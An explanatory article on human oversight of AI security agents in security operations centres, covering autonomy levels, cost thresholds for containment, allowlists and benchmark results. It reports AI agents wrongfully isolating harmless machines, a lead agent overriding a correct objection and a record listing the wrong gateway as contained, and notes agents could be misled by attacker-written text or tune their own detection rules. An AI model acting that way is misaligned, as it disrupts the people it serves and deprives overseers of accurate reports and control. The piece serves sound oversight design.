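# Supervising AI security agents: human oversight, escalation times for critical alerts, and the return to advisory mode

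## Security alerts, AI agents and the place of the human supervisor

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a login from an unusual country or a server suddenly contacting hundreds of unfamiliar addresses. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. For a long time, analysts sorted them by hand, with some help from fixed rules. Organisations now give part of this work to AI security agents. These programs, built on a language model, gather evidence about an alert, reach a verdict and sometimes act on it, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network or locking an account.

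People remain accountable for what the agent does. To supervise it, they have to settle which decisions it may make alone, which must go to a person and how quickly, and how to withdraw its authority when it goes wrong.

### One attack, from first alert to containment

An alert passes through up to four steps. First, a detection tool raises it. The second step is triage, in which the alert is either closed as harmless or escalated, meaning handed to a person for judgement. Investigation then establishes what happened, and containment limits the attack by isolating a machine or disabling an account.

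*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the timing of an attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, from the centre's logs and incident report. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker connected to a database server on which one username had no password, without triggering an alert. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and used it to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds, which set off the first alert. Over the next three and a half hours the server made 1,069 login attempts on outside machines, guessed at passwords and scanned further networks, and the number of alerts reached 1,101. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the incident and immediately blocked all traffic to and from the server. About an hour later the team had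 confirmation that one of the files was malicious. Obtaining the copy of the server needed for the forensic work took until 23 December.

Containment came 207 minutes after the first alert. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone understood what the alerts meant, and blocking the server took only moments.

Many SOCs divide the work among tiers of analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three: Tier 1 does the first triage, Tier 2 investigates what Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attackers that no alert has revealed. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) places containment with Tier 2 and adds a Tier 4, which handles policy and compliance and makes the high-level decisions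 in a crisis such as a ransomware outbreak.

SOCs used automation well before language models. The Illinois centre had a router that automatically blocked outside addresses when an alert matched a high-confidence pattern, and that night it blocked the attacker's scans of at least 35 internal machines. It had no rule for a compromised server inside the network attacking outside machines. Many SOCs also run playbooks, fixed workflows such as "if the mail contains this file, quarantine it", which handle only what their authors foresaw. An AI agent can choose which logs to read next and weigh what it finds, so it can work on cases that no playbook covers, but it can also make unforeseen mistakes.

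The agent does its largest share of the work at Tier 1, where it groups related alerts, looks up the machine and the user, dismisses alerts it judges harmless and ranks the rest. For Tier 2, it collects logs, reconstructs the attacker's path, proposes a response and carries out the containment if it has permission. For Tier 3, it searches the network for behaviour similar to a confirmed attack, while analysts check its hypotheses and tune the detection rules. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* describes the analyst's job as moving "from triaging alerts to supervising outcomes". It reports that agents automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations in Microsoft's own live environments, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. Microsoft distinguishes two layers of automation. Fixed, policy-bound controls lock an account or isolate a device within seconds when confidence is high,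 while language-model agents do the slower work of correlating evidence and coordinating a response. A claim that "the AI" contains attacks in minutes could refer to either layer, so buyers should ask which one.

### How many alerts, and how few attacks

SOCs rarely publish their internal data, so the Illinois measurement is unusually valuable. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, in two periods. The centre received an average of 134,738 alerts a day in the first period and 24,965 in the second, after it had introduced the automatic blocking and improved its rules.

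For the second period, the researchers also classified the alerts by cause. True attacks, meaning those that compromised a system or did damage, accounted for 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or about 0.01%. Another 27% came from failed attack attempts, nearly all of them scans. At least 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity was a scheduled vulnerability scan, a penetration test ordered by the centre, or an old system that the team had decided to tolerate. The cause of the remaining 24% was unknown, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this group may include some true attacks.

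The 0.01% figure needs careful handling because it rests on three attacks in 578 days, and the database break-in alone produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. If that attacker had kept quiet after getting in, the share would have been nearly a hundred times smaller. The figures also come from a single SOC, with an open research network that outsiders may legitimately use, and they exclude alerts from software on the machines themselves. The order of magnitude, with alerts from real attacks far rarer than one in a thousand, carries over to other centres better than the exact figure does.

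Such volumes encourage automation because people cannot review that many alerts by hand. After the router had dealt with 45% of the alerts, some 13,764 a day were left. At an assumed one minute each, which is too short for any alert that needs a log search, they would take 229 hours of work a day, or about 25 hours for each of the team's nine members.

Time of day adds to the problem. More of the centre's attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning. The SOC operates around the clock but has fewer people at night, while software works at the same pace at all hours.

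An agent should also be compared with a real team, which in effect closes some alerts without reading them. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a constant stream of weak alerts start to suppress whole categories and skim by severity score, which leaves blind spots that a capable attacker can use.

The sorting itself is difficult, however. To identify the benign triggers, the researchers had to go through the alerts category by category with two SOC analysts and sometimes ask users and administrators what they had been doing. Some internal scanners belonged to other departments that had never told the SOC about them. The most persistent apparent attacker in the dataset, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and not documented. An agent that reads only logs would have had no way to find this out. Much of the knowledge needed to tell a harmless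 alert from a dangerous one is held only by people, and an agent can use it only if someone has written it down where the agent can look.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms for human oversight can be distinguished by when a person becomes involved in a decision. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting, while a person watches and can intervene during or after the action. With a human out of the loop, nobody follows individual decisions, and people learn of them only later, in an audit or when something has broken.

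The idea behind the phrases comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how a person can direct a semi-autonomous underwater vehicle, an arrangement known as supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was leaving more and more operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People who supervise security agents risk ending up in the same position.

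Military writing on drones adopted the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". In its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the US Air Force expected people to move from being in the loop to being on it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" (quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*). In 2012 Human Rights Watch classified weapons by the human's position. Humans are in the loop if the weapon fires only on their command, on the loop if an operator supervises the weapon and can override it, and out of the loop if it needs no human input.

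Two points from that debate apply directly to a SOC. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reproduces the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A system with a human on the loop is therefore still autonomous. Human Rights Watch added that when the supervision is very limited, the human is effectively out of the loop. The same applies to a SOC analyst who can reverse any of the agent's closures but never opens a closed alert.

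Security software differs from weapons in that some of its mistakes are obvious and others are hard to see. If an agent wrongly isolates a payroll server, someone calls within minutes, but if it wrongly closes an alert, the attacker carries on unnoticed. Watching the agent is therefore a much better safeguard for containment than for triage, where a supervisor has to look for the mistakes.

Vendors mostly favour the on-the-loop position for most work. ReliaQuest's *Human-in-the-Loop vs Human-on-the-Loop* argues that, at thousands of alerts a day, requiring human approval for every action restores the bottleneck that automation was meant to remove. It would reserve prior approval for actions that are high-risk and hard to reverse. ReliaQuest sells a platform that works this way, but its point about alert volume holds regardless of who makes it. Deciding which actions need prior approval is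 a separate question, since even a routine account lockout becomes a different decision when the account belongs to the chief executive.

### Shadow, advisory and autonomous mode

The loop terms describe the human supervisor, but a SOC also needs terms for the agent's state. Three modes cover the important cases.

In shadow mode, the agent investigates live alerts and the system records its verdicts, but analysts don't see them. Someone later compares the agent's verdicts with the analysts' own. In advisory mode, analysts see the agent's findings and recommendations, but a person makes and carries out every decision. In autonomous mode, the agent closes alerts or takes permitted actions without prior approval.

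The night of the database attack shows how the three modes differ. Suppose a good agent had been running and had recognised the compromised server within a minute of the first alert, at 03:45. In shadow mode, its verdict would have gone into a file and the server would have stayed online until 07:11, as it actually did. In advisory mode, a recommendation to isolate the server would have appeared in the queue at 03:45, and the outcome would have depended on whether somebody was there to read it. In autonomous mode, with permission to isolate that kind of machine, the agent would have cut the server off more than three hours earlier than the analyst did. But with the same permission and a wrong verdict, it would have taken a researcher's legitimate server offline in the middle of the night, with nobody around to notice.

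Advisory mode saves little time unless people respond quickly, while in autonomous mode the quality of the agent's verdict directly affects operations. In an intermediate arrangement, the agent prepares an action and executes it once a person clicks "approve". This is also human-in-the-loop supervision, but it is slightly looser than advisory mode because the agent holds the credentials to act.

SOCs can grant an agent authority to act separately for each alert class, a group of alerts of the same kind. For example, the same agent can close phishing reports by itself but only advise on suspicious administrator logins. A kill switch withdraws the authority to act and returns the agent to advisory mode.

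### Five levels of autonomy and a formula

Mohsin and colleagues offer a finer scale, adapted from the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles. They assign each level a range of values for autonomy, *A*, between 0 and 1.

| Level | Range of *A* | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Nothing | Read logs, correlate events and block addresses by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and suggests steps | Make every decision |
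| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Handles routine detections and prepares responses | Approve or reject the critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing mail, blocks addresses, isolates machines | Review from time to time, step in on uncertain or novel cases |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Hunts, contains, restores systems and updates its own detection models | Set policy and audit |

Level 1 corresponds to advisory mode, and Levels 3 and 4 are forms of autonomous mode. The framework's descriptions of the levels are a better guide than its loop labels. It labels Level 2 "human-on-the-loop" although the agent waits for approval of critical actions, and Level 3 "human-in-the-loop" although analysts only supervise.

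The value of *A* for a given task comes from a formula:

*A* = 1 − (*w*₁*C* + *w*₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights between 0 and 1. The first bracket combines the reasons for caution, and the second reduces their effect as trust grows. The framework defines human involvement as the remainder, *H* = 1 − *A*.

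For example, isolating a server might have moderate complexity (*C* = 0.5) and high risk (*R* = 0.8), with equal weights of 0.5 and fairly good trust (*T* = 0.6). The first bracket is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 and the second is 0.4. Their product is 0.26, so *A* = 0.74, which is Level 3, and the agent may isolate the server by itself. If trust falls to 0.3, the product rises to 0.455 and *A* drops to about 0.55, which is Level 2, so the agent must ask first.

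The formula rests on a sensible idea, that an agent should earn its freedom and have less of it where mistakes would do more harm, but it fails in several cases as a rule for setting permissions. With full trust (*T* = 1), the second bracket is zero and *A* equals 1 however dangerous the action, so a fully trusted agent could wipe the main login server without approval. With no trust (*T* = 0), an easy, low-risk task (*C* = *R* = 0.2, equal weights of 0.5) still scores 0.8, which is Level 3. The weights do not have to add up to 1, and if both are 1 while *C* and *R* are 1 and *T* is 0, the result is −1, which is outside the scale. The ranges also leave gaps, so a task that scores 0.65 has no level.

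The inputs are a deeper problem. Mohsin and colleagues define trust as a weighted sum of explainability, past performance and low uncertainty, but these three quantities are unmeasured too. They give no procedure by which two SOCs assessing the same task would reach the same *C*, *R* or *T*, and nobody appears to have supplied one since. Their case study put an AI assistant into wargames on a simulated port, with four attackers and ten defenders, and reports that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. The assistant gained autonomy as the analysts came to trust it, and its autonomy levels were not calculated with the formula, so the case study does not fill the gap. The scheme is best treated as a vocabulary for discussing how much freedom an agent has, because a decision to grant that freedom needs quantities that a SOC can count.

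### Three rates and a running example

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, and one comes from a real attack. Its agent escalates 200 alerts to people and closes the other 9,800 itself.

The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks, which here means attacks that succeed unless somebody stops them. In this imaginary centre, it is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. That matches the share measured in Illinois, although the Illinois centre had only three successful attacks with matching alerts in 578 days and the imaginary centre has an attack every day. The base rate depends heavily on which attacks count as real. If the Illinois team had included failed attempts, its base rate would have been 27%, though the danger would have been the same.

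The automation rate is the share of alerts that no person handles, here 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98%. It measures the work the agent saves. The rate is the same whether the one real attack is among those 9,800 alerts or among the 200 that people handle.

The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the agent closes as harmless. One day of data is almost useless for estimating it, because with one attack the rate can only be 0% or 100%. Over 100 days the SOC faces 100 attacks, and if the agent closes five of them, the rate is 5%. Those five are among 980,000 closed alerts. Overall accuracy is a nearly worthless measure of such a system, because an agent that closed every alert would be right about 9,999 in every 10,000 and have an automation rate of 100%, but its false-negative rate would also be 100%.

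Because real attacks are so rare, at least 199 of the 200 alerts escalated to people each day are harmless, even though the agent wrongly escalates only about 2% of the harmless alerts it sees. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, an effect that Ndichu and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. For days at a time, the analysts in the example will see at most one real attack in 200 alerts, and they have to recognise it when it comes.

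A SOC that applies these definitions to its own records faces two complications. First, a single attack can raise many alerts, as the database break-in did with 1,101. An agent that closed 1,100 of them and escalated one would still have alerted a person to the attack, so the false-negative rate has to count attacks, not alerts. (In the running example, each attack raises one alert to keep the arithmetic simple.) Second, some attacks raise no alert. Of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre between 2018 and 2022, four produced no relevant network alert. Account owners discovered two of these, and other tools or parties, such as a mailing list for network administrators, revealed the other two. An agent that triages alerts cannot detect such attacks, and its false-negative rate can be zero while they continue.

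## Deciding which actions an agent may take without approval

The automation rate and the false-negative rate describe the agent's verdicts on alerts, not how well it handles containment. A SOC can therefore grant two kinds of authority. Authority over verdicts lets the agent close an alert as harmless. Authority over actions lets it change something outside the alert queue, for instance by isolating a machine or disabling an account.

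### Verdicts and actions

An agent should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is very small, because a wrongly closed alert can hide an intruder. Containment that causes little disruption can make sense on much weaker evidence. A 5% chance that an attacker controls a laptop is far too high for closing the alert, but it may be high enough to disconnect the laptop for half an hour while an analyst looks. A SOC could reasonably let an agent isolate laptops without letting it close the alerts about them. For phishing reports, it might do the opposite and let the agent close harmless reports while analysts decide on account lockouts.

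*PocketAgents* (2026), a design for a library of defensive agents, builds this separation into the software. The agent investigates with a limited set of evidence and produces a report in a fixed format, and a separate checkpoint determines whether the report may lead to a change in the environment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partner agencies, recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a SOC, the reader would query logs without holding any credentials for containment. The actuator would hold those credentials but accept only requests in a fixed form. A reader that reached a wrong conclusion could request an isolation but could not carry it out.

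### Reversibility, reach and the cost of waiting

The same guidance advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. For containment, a SOC can apply this by asking how easily people can reverse the action, how many people and systems it affects, and how much damage an attacker could do while the agent waits for approval.

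Practitioners disagree about which actions are reversible. *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), from the security monitoring vendor UnderDefense, sorts actions by reversibility alone. It lets the agent add a firewall rule, which it treats as reversible, but requires approval to isolate a machine, which it treats as irreversible. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads the AI practice at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that isolating a single machine is easy to undo and that an agent can do it with little or no approval.

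People who disagree about whether an action is reversible appear to mean different things by the word. Isolating a laptop is reversible in the technical sense, because reconnecting it takes minutes, but that doesn't undo the interruption to its user's client meeting. If every consequence must be undone, few actions qualify, and even a firewall rule that blocks a supplier's website for a morning does not. It is more useful to record the technical reversal and the lasting harm separately, and to consider how many people and systems the action affects.

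The following table applies these criteria to common responses. The last column gives a starting point for oversight, which each SOC should adjust to its own systems.

| Action | Reversal | Reach | Cost of waiting | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather logs, look up the user and machine | Nothing to reverse | None | Delays the whole investigation | Agent acts; the system logs every query |
| Remove a suspicious email from inboxes | Seconds | Its recipients | High, since someone may open it | Agent acts; analysts review a sample |
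| Block an outside address | Seconds | Everyone who uses that address | High if a machine is already contacting it | Agent acts on known malicious addresses; an analyst approves the rest |
| Stop a user from opening new sessions | Seconds | One user | High | Agent acts and notifies an analyst |
| Isolate one staff laptop | Minutes, but lost work stays lost | One user | High | Agent acts and notifies an analyst at once |
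| Disable an ordinary account | Minutes | One user, on every system | High | Agent acts and notifies an analyst at once |
| Disable an administrator's account or one that programs use | Minutes, but dependent services may fail | Many systems | Very high | An analyst approves first |
| Isolate a production server | Minutes to hours, and interrupted transactions may need repair | Customers and staff | Very high | An analyst approves first, with the system's owner if time allows |
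| Shut down a production system | Hours, and evidence in memory disappears | Possibly the whole organisation | Varies | A named manager approves and a person carries it out |

The commands to isolate a laptop and a production server may differ only in the machine's name. Permission therefore has to depend on both the action and the type of target, and the SOC needs a reliable inventory that records each machine's type. Security staff can't settle all of this alone because, as Slankamenac points out, an organisation's leadership has to say which processes must not be interrupted and in which ones an agent may act immediately.

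An agent can also cause an outage by repeating a permitted action. Isolating a laptop inconveniences one person, but an agent allowed to do that could isolate 300 in ten minutes. An hourly limit on isolations addresses this by requiring the agent to ask for approval once it reaches the limit. An analyst can then decide whether there is a real outbreak or the agent has mistaken a software update for one.

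Some actions should be left out of the table because an agent doesn't need them. Deleting logs or wiping a machine destroys evidence and rarely stops an attack faster than isolation does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### A threshold for acting before a person answers

The table relies on judgement, but a simple calculation explains why the middle rows differ from the last ones. Suppose an agent has an alert and can either contain the suspected attack now or wait for a person. Let *p* be the probability that the alert comes from a real attack, *D* the damage from a wrongful action, such as lost work or sales, and *L* the loss the organisation avoids by not waiting. Assume for the moment that the person, once present, always decides correctly, and that containment stops the attack.

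| | Real attack (probability *p*) | Harmless activity (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | *D* |
| Wait for a person | *L* | 0 |

The table leaves out costs that arise either way, such as damage from before the alert. On average, acting now costs (1 − *p*)*D* and waiting costs *pL*. Acting is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

Adding *pD* to both sides gives *p*(*D* + *L*) > *D*, and dividing by *D* + *L* gives the rule:

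act if *p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to answer, and an attacker does $20,000 of damage in that time. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200, so the agent should isolate it without approval if the probability of a real attack is above 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. Wrongly isolating a production database costs $300,000 because orders stop. The threshold is then 300,000 / 320,000, or about 94%, and below it the agent should wait for an answer.

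These amounts are invented. A SOC has to estimate its own with the people who run the systems, and the threshold can change a great deal with those estimates. The example uses the same *L* for both machines to show the effect of *D*, but an attacker inside a customer database could do far more damage than one on a laptop. If *L* for the database were $2 million, the threshold would fall to about 13%. An expensive wrongful action is therefore a reason to require approval only if the loss from waiting is not much larger.

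#### How the human response time changes the threshold

*L* depends on how long the agent would have to wait. If damage grows steadily at the same rate, a three-minute wait costs $2,000, and a three-and-a-half-hour wait, close to the delay on the night of the Illinois database attack, costs $140,000.

| Time until a person answers | *L* | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the database |
|---|---|---|---|
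| 3 minutes | $2,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 30 minutes | $20,000 | 1% | 94% |
| 3.5 hours | $140,000 | 0.1% | 68% |

A faster human response lowers *L*, which raises the threshold and weakens the case for autonomy. An organisation has much more to gain from letting the agent act first if its queue is unattended overnight than if an analyst can look within three minutes. Even with an unattended queue, the figure for the database shows that the agent would need strong evidence.

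A faster response can also lower *D*, because the analyst reconnects a wrongly isolated machine sooner. If both costs shrank in proportion, the threshold would not change. In practice part of *D* is fixed, since the interruption has already broken a transaction or a phone call by the time anyone responds. Even where the threshold does not change, a shorter wait lowers both costs, so less money depends on whether the agent acts or asks.

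#### Applying the rule to the 200 escalated alerts

In the running example, the agent escalates 200 alerts a day and at most one is real, so the average escalated alert has at most a 0.5% chance of being a real attack, which is below the 1% threshold for isolating a laptop. If each alert concerned a different laptop and the agent isolated all 200, the 199 wrongful isolations would cost $39,800, while the one correct isolation would save $20,000.

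Now suppose the agent can pick out the 20 most suspicious alerts and the real attack is always among them. The probability that a selected alert is the real attack rises to 5%. Isolating those 20 laptops costs $3,800 in wrongful isolations and saves $20,000. Autonomy is worthwhile here because the agent can rank the alerts, even though 95% of the isolations are wrongful.

Few organisations would accept that percentage. Slankamenac suggests that leadership might tolerate one or two wrongful actions in a hundred, a much stricter standard than the calculation gives for laptops. A stricter standard makes sense because *D* rises as mistakes accumulate. After the tenth wrongful isolation, staff begin to complain, find ways around the security software or demand exemptions, and the next one costs more than $200.

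#### Where the probability comes from

An agent's report of "95% confident" can't serve as the probability in the rule until someone has checked, over many past alerts with that score, how many turned out to be attacks. For laptops a rough estimate is enough, since both 10% and 60% are far above the threshold. For the database, the SOC would have to tell 90% from 97%, and it will seldom have enough comparable incidents to do so. The need for such a precise estimate from so little data is a stronger reason to require approval for expensive actions than the 94% threshold itself.

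The rule also needs the probability that this action will stop the attack, which may be lower than the probability that an attack exists. If the agent recognises an intrusion but isolates the wrong server, the organisation bears *D* and still suffers the attack.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would require agents to justify each containment in similar terms. The agent has to weigh data security against availability and business continuity, cite log records as evidence, and describe the likely result of taking no action. A SOC could require the same of every recommendation, so that the approving analyst can challenge explicit estimates of the harm from acting and from not acting.

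*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design that automatically sends very uncertain decisions to a person and provides a script for reversing every proposed action. The escalation depends on the agent's uncertainty scores being sound, so those scores still need checking against past cases.

#### Partial precautions

An agent usually has options between isolating a database and doing nothing. Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at the security company Sophos, told PCQuest that some protective actions can begin before the investigation ends. His examples are restricting a suspicious process from moving across systems and preventing a user from opening additional sessions.

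Such a step lowers *D* a lot and *L* somewhat. Suppose that cutting the database's outgoing internet connections, while customers can still place orders, costs $5,000 if the alert is harmless and prevents half of the $20,000 loss if it is real. The threshold then falls from 94% to 5,000 / 15,000, or about 33%. An agent permitted to take only this step can reduce losses at night without having the power to stop sales.

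### Tests of containment by AI agents

The calculation assumes that the agent can tell which machine to contain. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested this in a simulation. In each episode, one attack moves from a phishing email through stolen credentials and further machines to the theft of data. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate machines, block domains and reset user accounts within 15 steps. The attack keeps advancing unless the agent contains it. The scoring counts the actions the agent carries out and ignores what it claims about them in its report.

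Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. Depending on the model, at least one containment action occurred in 62.5 to 100% of episodes, and at least one wrongful containment action in 45 to 82.5%. The fourth column below shows the share of episodes with any containment action in which at least one was wrongful.

| Model | Episodes with containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Wrongful share of the episodes with containment | Average step of first containment |
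|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat correctly, but they also contained harmless machines, domains or accounts. About three in ten containment actions were wrongful. Only 37.5 to 54.2% of containment actions came after the model had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target. An organisation that checked only whether the models identified the threat would have thought them ready to act.

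Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it waited longest and had the lowest share of wrongful episodes. The fourth column supports a less favourable reading, because once Sonnet acted, it made a wrongful containment about as often as DeepSeek and Gemini did. Its lower overall share comes mostly from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing.

That matters because the scoring has no penalty for failing to contain, so a model that never acted would have a perfect record of avoiding wrongful containment. The attacker carried on in those 15 episodes, and the score did not reflect the damage. *OpenSec* therefore measures *D* and leaves out *L*.

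The study has other limits. It has a single author and uses simulated logs rather than real machines. It did not test human analysts, so nobody knows how often they would isolate the wrong machine under the same conditions. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act. Every episode contained an attack, so the results don't show what the models would do with the harmless alerts that fill a real queue. The paper gives the number of standard scenarios as 20 in one place and 40 in another, so the 40 episodes may not have been 40 different incidents. The developers of all four models have since released successors.

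In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including later ones from the same four developers, on a different part of the job. They attacked ten cloud machines in a laboratory and saved a copy of each disk. The agent had to work out what had happened from the copy, the alerts and the scan results, then write a plan to repair the damage. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints, and their grades closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 60.

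Every model scored higher on detection than on planning. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 79.0% on detection and 65.7% on planning, although its averages omit one machine because it refused that task. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model found and planned to fix everything on any of the ten machines.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to incomplete fixes. The models typically recommended stopping the malicious process and deleting its file, which is correct, but omitted changing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the legitimate service still worked. Written procedures from an experienced response team helped considerably, raising GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score on another machine fell by 12 percentage points with them, possibly because the model stopped searching after working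 through the listed categories.

*SecRespond* does not update the figures for wrongful containment, because the models wrote plans but did not carry them out. No published test appears to have repeated Barnes's measurement with newer models, so it is unknown whether they show more restraint. Both studies found that current models recognise an attack more easily than they respond to it well. *SecRespond* also gives a reason to keep an incident open after an agent has isolated a machine. Isolation may give defenders time, but a person still has to check what else the attacker left behind.

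### Allowlists

An allowlist names the actions an agent may take, and the system refuses everything else. If the system uses a list of forbidden actions instead, it allows any harmful action that the list omits.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the language model can only choose from a closed list of intentions, such as isolating a machine. Ordinary software turns the choice into a fixed operating-system command and checks each detail, including the target, before sending it. In trials with three simulated attacks, two kinds of mistake occurred: an imprecise target and a departure from the intended action. The software stopped both before any command reached a machine.

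A useful entry on the list specifies both the action and the conditions attached to it. For example, an entry might let the agent isolate a staff laptop if software on the laptop itself has detected malware and the laptop is not on the list of exempt machines. The agent could do this up to five times an hour and would have to message the analyst on duty immediately each time. In the earlier calculation, the limits on machine type and hourly use keep *D* small, and the required evidence raises *p*.

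The system has to enforce these conditions outside the language model. Agents read emails, logs and web pages that attackers may have written, and such text can mislead them. Slankamenac gives the example of a prompt that tells the agent not to disable privileged accounts without approval. He says the agent will probably comply, but if the rule really matters, the workflow should require approval before the agent can disable such an account. For the same reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

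Allowlists also go out of date. A machine listed in the inventory as a spare laptop may now be the server that prints shipping labels, and the agent would still have permission to isolate it. The guidance warns that a stale list can give an agent more access than intended and recommends rechecking permission at every request.

Even a current allowlist cannot ensure that the agent picks the right target among the permitted ones. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident involving two gateways through which staff connect to a network. The lead agent ordered a second agent to contain one gateway. The second agent found that the attacker was on the other and objected. The lead agent refused to change the target, and the second agent's final record still listed the wrong gateway as contained. An allowlist that permitted containing either gateway would have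 allowed the order.

This is one case and gives no failure rate, but it is relevant to the Australian guidance, which suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. A second agent adds protection only if its objection blocks the action. It adds less if both agents use the same model and read the same logs, because they are then likely to make the same mistake.

### Closing alerts and changing detection rules

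An agent that closes thousands of alerts from one noisy rule will eventually have grounds to suggest changing the rule. Letting it do so has a much larger effect than letting it decide verdicts, even though it looks like a small extension of that authority.

Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 daily alerts in the running example come from one rule, and all of them have been harmless so far. If the agent closes them one by one, analysts in the SOC can still sample and reopen them, but if it switches the rule off, there are no records to review. An attacker who later does what the rule was meant to detect would raise no alert, and the missed attack would not be counted in the false-negative rate.

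The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) covers systems that collect logs and raise alerts, and systems that run automated responses. It describes tuning rules and filters as continuous work for people who know the organisation's network. Filters that are not sensitive enough miss real incidents, and the danger is greater when a security team relies on the platform to raise the alarm. An agent that tuned its own filters would decide which evidence it and its supervisors see.

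Permission to close alerts should therefore not include permission to change detection rules, add exceptions or stop collecting a log. The agent can still draft a change, but it should state how many alerts the change would remove and whether the rule has ever caught a real attack. Each change should require an analyst's approval and have an expiry date. Narrow exceptions are safer than broad ones, so an analyst could reasonably exempt the address of the Illinois centre's undocumented test scanner, but not all scanning.

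### Should a person approve every containment?

Some practitioners would require human approval for every significant containment. UnderDefense requires it for isolating a machine, suspending an account, revoking privileges and resetting credentials. It reports that about 70% of organisations let AI recommend actions but have people approve them, while about 14% let AI fix problems unsupervised. These are a vendor's figures and need some caution. The national agencies likewise advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice would rule out most of the containments in the table.

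*OpenSec* supports this caution. Where fixed controls already handle the clearest attacks, as in Microsoft's arrangement, the cases left for a language-model agent are more ambiguous, so the agent is less likely to judge them correctly.

The main objection to requiring approval is delay. Slankamenac warns that an organisation can automate the entire investigation and still have the response "sitting with one person waiting to approve it". According to the Australian Signals Directorate's earlier guidance, automated responses can keep up with attackers who use automation, but they can also mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services.

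ReliaQuest's argument from alert volume is sound for closing alerts, but it applies much less to containment, which is far rarer. If the agent in the running example proposes 20 isolations a day and an analyst needs two minutes to check each one, approval takes 40 minutes of work a day. The main drawback is the delay while each request waits for review.

Whether the agent should isolate the 20 suspicious laptops without approval depends on how long an analyst would take to answer. If the wait is 30 minutes, isolating them all immediately costs $3,800 in wrongful isolations and saves $20,000. If an analyst answers within three minutes, the wrongful isolations still cost about $3,800 but save only $2,000, so it is better to ask. At night, when nobody is at the queue for three and a half hours, the saving rises to $140,000. On these invented figures, the SOC should require approval while analysts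 are on duty and let the agent isolate laptops by itself when they are not.

A time limit on approval requests can adjust the agent's authority to the staff available, without anyone having to predict staffing. If nobody responds to a request to isolate a laptop within a set number of minutes, the agent isolates it and notifies the analyst on call. For a production server, the agent should instead call a second person and leave the server online or under a partial precaution until someone answers.

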